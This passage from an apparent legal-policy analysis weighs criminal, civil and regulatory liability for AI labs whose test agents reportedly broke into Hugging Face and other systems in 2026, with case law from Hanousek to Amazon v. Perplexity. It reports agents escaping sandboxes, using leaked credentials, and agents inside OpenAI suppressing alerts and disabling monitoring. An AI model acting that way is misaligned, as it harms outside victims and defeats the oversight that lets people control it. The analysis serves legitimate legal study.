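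Companies already have a reason to be careful, which is to protect their reputations, but it was not enough in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic did stop the tests concerned within days of the first disclosures, without any new criminal law. It is hard to tell how much a criminal penalty would add.

### Prison for carelessness

The fairness argument for requiring a guilty mind is weaker against punishing recklessness, because a reckless person has seen the danger and had a chance to avoid it. The argument is much stronger against the developer's offence, if "should have known" does apply to criminal as well as civil liability. A small team might release an agent and not realise how well it could hack until the police contacted them.

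American courts have nevertheless allowed prison for negligence. Edward Hanousek supervised rock quarrying for a railway in Alaska. In 1994 a contractor's backhoe operator accidentally hit an oil pipeline beside the track, spilling oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek was off duty at home, but he had left that stretch of pipeline unprotected. A jury convicted him under the Clean Water Act of negligently discharging oil, and he received six months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), holding that ordinary negligence was enough.

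The responsible-officer cases have also led to prison sentences. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority relied on the executives' own negligence, and the dissenting judge thought the Constitution forbade prison without a guilty mind.

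Congress could probably make negligent deployment a crime, but these cases are poor evidence that it should. Oil and food companies had decades of experience and detailed safety rules, whereas AI developers do not yet agree on what counts as adequate containment, and a safeguard that seems reasonable now may be useless in a few months. The offence would be easier to justify if Congress required a gross departure from normal care, as the *Model Penal Code* does for negligence, or if it kept prison for recklessness and punished mere carelessness with fines.

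### Open-weight models and security testing

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safety training. If "reasonable safeguards" had to withstand a determined user, no developer could release a capable open-weight model in the United States without legal risk. But a rule that only required the safeguards to work on the day of release would do little about the copies most likely to cause harm.

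In a letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models expand defensive capabilities and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the models are more likely to do the opposite (葉 describes both positions). Both sides have commercial interests at stake, and the letter concerned bans, not liability. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, warned that two of Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. These predictions concern other proposals, so they are weak evidence of how many developers this bill would discourage.

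Supporters can reply that the operator's offence would still apply to anyone who runs a downloaded model recklessly. The operator may be the better person to hold liable once the developer no longer controls the model. The offence would not help much if the operator were anonymous or abroad.

Security testers have a more specific reason to worry, because the agents they use to hack with permission may stray onto a machine outside the agreed scope. That is not a crime today because it is accidental, but under the bill it could lead to a dispute over whether the tester was reckless. Mishcon de Reya makes the related point that companies whose defensive work extends beyond their own systems cannot count on prosecutors to use their discretion not to charge them.

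The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research provides only some reassurance, because if the bill let state attorneys general bring CFAA cases, a researcher could follow the federal policy and still face charges from a state. There is some evidence that legal threats affect researchers. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Those answers concerned ordinary research under existing laws, and people don't always do what they say they might. Writing a defence for good-faith testing into the bill would answer most of the objection.

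Developers afraid of prosecution might also make their models' safety filters stricter, blocking more hacking requests from everyone, including defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' filters rejected the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking models were running with their refusals turned off.

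### Whether companies would still report incidents

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 intrusions came from the companies responsible. Anthropic, for example, searched its own test runs voluntarily. If each discovery could become evidence in a criminal trial, the company's lawyers might advise it not to search, or to publish much less.

Yet companies already withhold a good deal without such a threat. OpenAI was slow to disclose both the Medicare breach and the takeover of the German wiki. Voluntary disclosure has some value, but the record Congress would be putting at risk is already incomplete.

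One reply is to make reporting compulsory. Ohm told the senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group exploits them. At the same hearing Chris Painter, the president of METR, called for more public disclosure of incidents and of what the models can do (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A separate bill would give companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The kill-switch bill would also require companies to preserve forensic records, so that investigators could check the companies' accounts of what happened (Representative Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

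A duty to report helps only if breaking it is riskier than obeying it. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, because he had hidden a theft of data on 57 million people. The public learned of the theft only because Uber's new chief executive disclosed it. An AI company could keep an intrusion secret for a long time if the victim never noticed, and a criminal penalty for the intrusion itself would give the company another reason to hide it.

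Aviation regulators have handled this conflict by rewarding prompt reports. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Congress could go further for AI companies and bar prosecutors from using a prompt, complete report against the company that made it, but let them use evidence from other sources. That would keep some of the deterrent, but a reckless company that reported quickly might escape conviction because prosecutors couldn't prove the case without its report.

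## The view that civil suits and regulators should do the work

Even if no prosecutor can convict an AI company over its agents' break-ins, a court may still make it pay or change how it works. Supporters of civil suits and regulation accept that hacking law has a gap, but think judges and regulators can deal with most of the problem without new criminal offences. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying the rule is the same for a car or a toy: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

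A civil plaintiff usually must show only that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. The lower civil standard helps when facts are disputed, such as who at OpenAI understood which alert. More importantly, many civil duties concern how carefully a company behaved, so a court can hold it liable for an intrusion that nobody there wanted. H. L. A. Hart's objection to punishing people who had no fair chance to obey the law also has less force because nobody goes to prison, although a very large penalty can still be unfair.

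### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office had announced an investigative subpoena about seven weeks earlier (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

One of the two state statutes cited in the complaint's caption is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the claim under this law as an accusation that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing. The California Attorney General alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal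 policies. To win this claim, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people, but it does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

Bonta could also use California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, to show that OpenAI's conduct was "unlawful", because a plaintiff can base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of almost any other law. But he would then have to prove that somebody acted knowingly, which the rest of his case does not require.

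The other statute lets public officials stop a public nuisance. In California, that means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, property or comfort of a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

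Bonta's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The state had to prove that the companies knew lead paint was hazardous there, but not that they knew which children it would poison. Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, since it knew its models were dangerous and still tested them behind flawed barriers. Knowledge of a general danger like this may well be enough for a nuisance claim, though it is not enough for the CFAA.

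Other courts have been less willing to use nuisance law against modern industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling lawful products. OpenAI could also argue that the July attack had one main victim and is over, so there is nothing left to stop. To show that there is still something to stop, Bonta can point to OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites this disclosure.

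The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement (giving up profits from the wrongful conduct). Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention damages. Penalties go to the government, so the suit would probably not compensate Hugging Face.

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that most of the cases the company has identified were of low severity and had little or no impact. Boone reports that Pusateri also listed the company's actions since July, including publishing technical reports and strengthening safeguards. If true, these claims are good reasons for a judge to order less, but they do not show that the attack was unforeseeable.

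No later filing in the case is known, which isn't surprising because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta only repeated the allegations, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The suit could reveal incident details that Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding, even before any judgment, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Before a civil trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses to cooperate.

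### Negligence

A victim could also sue for negligence. The victim must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Establishing a duty of care is unlikely to be the main difficulty in California, where everyone owes a general duty of ordinary care and judges make exceptions only for whole categories of conduct. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, and a motorist veered off the road, hit the truck and died. The California Supreme Court held that the truck driver owed a duty of care because collisions of that general kind are foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted this one. An intrusion by an AI agent could meet the same test if intrusions of that general kind were foreseeable.

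A court would then have to decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable. OpenAI has some support for its claim that other labs have the same problem, since Bot Mutiny cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said their models staged similar attacks. But common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

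The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle. Under the *economic loss rule*, courts generally do not compensate people for negligence that costs them money without injuring them or damaging their property. In 2015 a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses sued for lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no clear way to limit such claims once it allowed some.

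The dental clinic could argue that the freight company's agent damaged its property by corrupting its records, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. If the agent had only read the records, the cost of investigating might be purely economic loss. A payment company that lost fees while the clinic was closed would almost certainly recover nothing.

Many victims of the 2026 intrusions may be in the same position as a clinic whose files an agent only read. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. He also reports that, according to the state, some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Courts make exceptions to the rule when the parties have a special relationship, but the victims generally had no dealings with OpenAI about the tests.

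Plaintiffs have a better chance when software stops a business from operating. In 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a claim of gross negligence against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed Delta's computers and led the airline to cancel about 7,000 flights. However, Delta was CrowdStrike's customer, and the judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

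### Hacking statutes in civil court

The CFAA allows civil suits that largely avoid the economic loss rule. Anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation can sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, and "loss" includes the cost of investigating an intrusion. The plaintiff must show one of five listed kinds of harm, usually losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Hugging Face would probably meet these conditions, and it has until the summer of 2028 to change its mind about suing.

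But the plaintiff would have to prove a violation of the CFAA, which requires intentional access. A lower standard of proof doesn't help much if there is no evidence that any human wanted the intrusion. The plaintiff can't avoid that requirement by calling the agent a badly designed program, because Congress barred CFAA suits for negligent software design. That restriction does not prevent a negligence claim under state law.

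California's section 502 also allows civil suits, but only by the owner or lessee of the computer or data. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) instead sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, citing the alleged violation of section 502 as the unlawful practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing.

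Section 502 requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If LASST can't prove either, it can still argue that OpenAI acted unfairly by leaving other people to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. This argument does not depend on the hacking statute and looks stronger on the known facts.

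A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property. LASST argues that it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision lends this argument some support. It held that a medical association could rely on staff time spent responding to a policy of the insurer Aetna. OpenAI told *Wired* that LASST's suit was "completely without merit".

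LASST is asking for injunctions, not damages. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. That wording might achieve little on its own, because OpenAI could obey it and still lose control of an agent by accident. LASST also wants the court to prohibit unfair practices generally, which might cover careless testing if the judge made the order specific enough.

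### California's rule against blaming the AI

LASST relies on a Californian statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI did at least two of these things, so it could not escape liability just by saying that its agents acted on their own.

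The statute removes one defence, but it does not make a company liable whenever its AI does damage. The plaintiff must still prove each element of the claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Suppose a lab isolates its test machines properly, checks them and watches every run, but an agent escapes through a flaw that no expert knew about. The lab could not blame the agent, but it could still win a negligence case by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

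AB 316 is most useful when the claim rests on a duty of care. Under section 502, LASST still has to prove knowledge. AB 316's reference to harm "to the plaintiff" could also be a problem for LASST, since the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI might argue that LASST chose to spend its staff's time on the incident.

### The case for and against strict liability

Some scholars would make AI companies pay for certain harms however careful they had been. The House of Lords applied the same idea in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner, had a reservoir built on his land in Lancashire, and the water burst through disused shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the Lords held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

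American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. In the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 paper that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous.

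One argument for strict liability is that outsiders know too little to prove negligence easily. The victim must identify a precaution the lab should have taken, which is difficult when the lab has the records and experts disagree about what adequate containment is. A lab that has to pay regardless of fault also has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to ask whether a dangerous test is worth running at all. Bonta makes a related point about fairness in his complaint, saying that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

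Judge Richard Posner gave an influential argument against strict liability in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). A tank car had leaked a toxic chemical in a railway yard near Chicago, and the railroad wanted the manufacturer that shipped the chemical to pay for the clean-up regardless of fault. Posner rejected this claim because careful handling and maintenance could have prevented the leak, and negligence law already gave people a reason to be careful. If Toby Walsh is right that OpenAI could easily have prevented the Medicare breach, Posner's reasoning applies there too.

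The requirement of physical harm is another obstacle, because a court may not count copying a private code repository as physical harm. Strict liability could also be hard on small developers, who might be unable to buy insurance, and on security testers whose agents stray outside the agreed scope. These objections are weaker if the rule covers only companies that test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards turned off. Few companies run such tests on the most capable models, and most of those that do can pay for the damage.

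### Liability bills in Congress

California and other states already impose strict liability for defective products. But that doctrine traditionally applies to products a company has put on the market, and OpenAI had never released the research model behind much of the attack on Hugging Face.

Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court. A plaintiff could allege a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. State attorneys general could also sue. The senators were responding mainly to chatbots that had harmed children, and their bill fits those cases better than intrusions. The victim of an escaped agent is usually not the developer's customer, and a warning to users would not have helped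 Hugging Face.

The CLAIM Act is aimed more directly at the problem. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in October to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, including organisations in Hugging Face's position. How much easier would depend on whether it changes the economic loss rule or only confirms that developers have a duty of care.

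Neither bill is known to have become law by early December. Hawley also supports criminal liability for companies that deploy agents recklessly, so he evidently sees the two approaches as compatible.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs over possible dangers to consumers' digital security, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a *Guardian* report. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC had not publicly accused either company of a violation.

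The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit held that poor computer security can be an unfair practice. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and taken data on more than 600,000 customers. An FTC case against an AI lab would be less straightforward, because Hugging Face is a business and was not buying anything from OpenAI. The agency would have to show that such attacks are likely to injure consumers, or focus on what the labs told their customers about safety.

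State officials have also tried to stop the tests without going to court. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led a coalition of 15 attorneys general who asked OpenAI in a letter to halt all the tests that led to the hack until it could show that they were under control. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the letter, but it did have to respond to the subpoena that Alabama's attorney general announced in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

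Regulators also need to find out what happened. California's new law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Penalties that a rich company can afford

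The main criticism of the civil route is that a rich company can treat penalties as a business expense. California alleges about 80 losses of control. If a court counted each as one violation and imposed the full $2,500 for each, OpenAI would pay about $200,000, a trivial amount for one of the world's largest AI companies.

Much larger penalties can have the same problem. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, roughly a month of its revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order. The company's share price rose when news of the settlement came out.

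The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted each misleading communication separately, which produced some 240,000 violations. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI misled its users about safety, he could argue for a similar method, and the penalty would no longer be trivial.

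Supporters also reply that courts can do more than impose fines. A court could issue an injunction requiring OpenAI to stop certain tests or let outsiders inspect them, and could hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. Regulators have occasionally made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Losing a valuable model would probably worry an AI lab more than most fines would.

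Florida is already testing how far a court will go in a suit it filed against OpenAI in June. The suit concerns harm from ChatGPT, not intrusions, but it combines claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which would make it harder to dismiss a judgment as a company expense. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny.

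Disgorgement may be hard to apply to tests. Nobody pays OpenAI to run ExploitGym, so a judge would have to work out how much of its later income came from testing models unsafely. An injunction would be hard to write because it must tell the company what to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not say what such a programme would involve. A judge who wanted to make OpenAI's tests safer would therefore have to spell out what adequate containment means.

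## Whether the user, the company or the agent made the access

The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so the person who made the access must also be the one who intended it. That person is obvious when a human is at the keyboard, but with an AI agent, a user sets the task, a company's model chooses the steps, and the requests may leave from the user's computer or the company's. Lawyers are divided on whether to charge the AI companies, and they disagree first about who made the access.

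A federal appeals court first ruled on this question in August 2026, in a civil suit about online shopping. Judges read the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases, so the ruling also matters to prosecutors.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

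Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

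Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502, California's hacking law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' sites.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, though she had indicated that the decision was close. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Mondaq, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data the agents had collected. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the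 Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered users a reward for inviting friends, then caused invitations to be sent through Facebook's message system. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. The Ninth Circuit held that continuing violated the CFAA, because Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun, and said the bank could ban that person even though the friend had agreed to lend the key.

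At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar comparison. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, he said the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first time a federal appeals court has considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so they did not decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission.

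Smith began with *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, a word that covers people and corporations. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person", so it could not have made the access. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's computer and returned instructions, which Smith did not think amounted to entering Amazon's system. Smith therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

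Smith also relied on the rule that courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute against liability. He reasoned that if Perplexity were an intruder, customers who asked the Assistant to shop for them might be guilty of conspiring with it or helping it, and he doubted that Congress wanted that. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges there had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook.

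The opinion is least convincing on section 502, which also covers a person who "causes to be accessed" a computer. Smith accepted that California's definition of access may be broader, but took only a paragraph to reach the same result. A company whose servers choose each step of a purchase seems at least to help cause the access.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that the ruling exposed website owners and the public to the "rogue actions" of AI agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A software industry association supported the request. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit denied it on 10 September, so Smith's opinion stands. But the opinion only predicts the likely outcome of the case, and Amazon can still try to prove its claims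 before Chesney with more evidence. Smith said he was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and he left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

### How far the result depended on the system's design

Smith did not decide whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself would be entering the website. In MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the software association complains of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), similarly thinks providers will become responsible once they cross "some undefined and currently invisible line". He compares this to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a software company whose customers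 used its program to get scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, which are unclear, the customers ran the program, but the company relayed their requests through its own network addresses.

The Assistant's design also may not be typical for long. Zefang Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agents are moving from users' machines to those of the providers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI supplies. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay will pose greater legal risk.

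Suppose two neighbours each ask an AI agent to reorder the same printer ink. One agent works through the browser on a laptop, and the other runs in the provider's data centre. Both use the same model, open the same pages and press the same buttons. On Smith's reasoning, the first neighbour accessed the shop's website, but the provider may have accessed it for the second. Neither neighbour would know that the law treated them differently. A judge could still extend the ruling to the second neighbour, because Smith's worry about turning customers into criminals applies equally to both.

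Wu would let a provider share the user's permission when its agent carries out the user's task, unless the website could show that the provider had used the session for its own purposes. If the provider copied the neighbours' order histories to build an advertising business, it would lose that protection. Wu takes the idea from employment law, in which an employer is liable for an employee who makes a detour while on the employer's business, but not for one who goes off on a "frolic" of their own.

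This test is better than one based on the location of a server, because it depends on what the agent did. One objection is that the website never sees the user's instructions. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests it received and obtain the rest of the evidence in a lawsuit. A more serious objection is that the test covers only agents acting for the user or the provider, while the AI agents of 2026 did things that neither had asked for.

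### Applying the ruling to other agents

The table shows who made the access in four situations on each approach.

| Situation | Chesney's approach | Ninth Circuit's approach | Wu's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopping agent in the user's own browser | The provider | The user | The user |
| The same agent on the provider's servers | The provider | Left open | The user |
| An agent in the user's browser that hacks a site to finish its task | The provider | Probably the user | Unclear |
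| A company's own agent in a test | The company | Probably the company | The company |

The shopping agent is the easy case because the same person made the access, intended it and had an account with the shop. If the shop bans agents in its terms of service, the user may have broken a contract. Goldman wonders whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users too. That is conceivable, though the Justice Department would not usually bring a charge over terms of service alone.

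Cases where an agent goes beyond its user's task are harder. In the Australian case of the sold-out fitness class, the man asked only for a place, and his agent allegedly hacked the booking system. If this had happened in California with the agent running in his browser, his computer would have sent the requests, so on Smith's reasoning he probably accessed the system. But under *Van Buren*, entering a closed part of a system is separate from entering the part open to members, and he intended only to enter the members' part. He would therefore lack intent to enter the closed part, even if he counts as the person who accessed it.

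If the agent had run on its provider's servers, the provider might have made the access instead, with even less knowledge of what was happening. Wu's test does not help here. The agent was still trying to do what its user wanted, but a request for a place in a class does not include permission to hack. The user had no such permission to pass on, and the provider had given the agent no task of its own.

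In OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, the company was also the user. If the agent is a tool and cannot access anything in the legal sense, the company most plausibly made the access. The ruling that protected Perplexity therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its agents, rather than the company, broke into Hugging Face. Robert Tappan Morris's conviction over his worm's intrusions also supports attributing the agents' access to the company.

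A court would more likely than not hold that OpenAI made the access, because its agents were still working on the test it had set, so it was arguably still using them. A defence lawyer could reasonably answer that people access a computer with a tool only while they are using it, and that OpenAI was not using the agents for this attack. Smith wrote of the Assistant helping the user to carry out "specific acts", and nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

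Even then, a prosecutor would have proved the act but not the intent. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that the Assistant "has no 'intent' apart from what the user directs it to do". If that is also true of OpenAI's agents, their decision to use a leaked credential cannot count as the company's criminal intent. A prosecutor who calls the agent a tool can therefore argue that the accused made the access, but cannot rely on the agent's intent, even though the agent is the only participant that seems to have chosen the target.

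This dispute matters less outside the United States. In Britain the accused only has to have caused a computer to perform a function, and in Australia conduct that substantially contributes to an access is enough. A court in either country could skip most of Smith's analysis and consider what the people involved intended and knew.

### Whether the agent's own aims can count as intent

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out the functional view of legal intent that Above the Law drew on. It cites experiments in which agents kept pursuing a goal and worked out strategies that nobody had given them. Under its proposal, a court would weigh a list of factors to decide whether an agent's conduct was intentional for a specific legal purpose. Responsibility could then fall on a developer, operator or user, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the paper. On this view, the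 agents' choice of Hugging Face as a target could supply the intent that nobody has found among OpenAI's staff.

A common objection is that punishing software is pointless. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, as saying "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". In a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she adds that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. These are strong arguments against putting an agent on trial, but they have less force against Gervais and Nay, who would hold humans or companies liable.

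The better objection is that the company would be convicted based on an intention that no human had. Even a company that had taken every sensible precaution could be guilty of an intentional crime, which is close to strict liability. Judges also have little room to adopt the idea under the present CFAA, because the Ninth Circuit views an agent as a tool.

### Treating agents as risky and without intentions

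Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, start from the opposite premise. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI agents, or at least those existing when they wrote, do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If the law requires intention, people might escape liability by giving a job to an AI program. Ayres and Balkin therefore propose objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen.

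Existing law can either presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, or disregard intention and impose a duty of care or strict liability. Ayres and Balkin explain in a summary for an Oxford law blog that, either way, the responsible parties are the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program. They think people should have to take at least as much care when they use an AI agent as when they use a human one.

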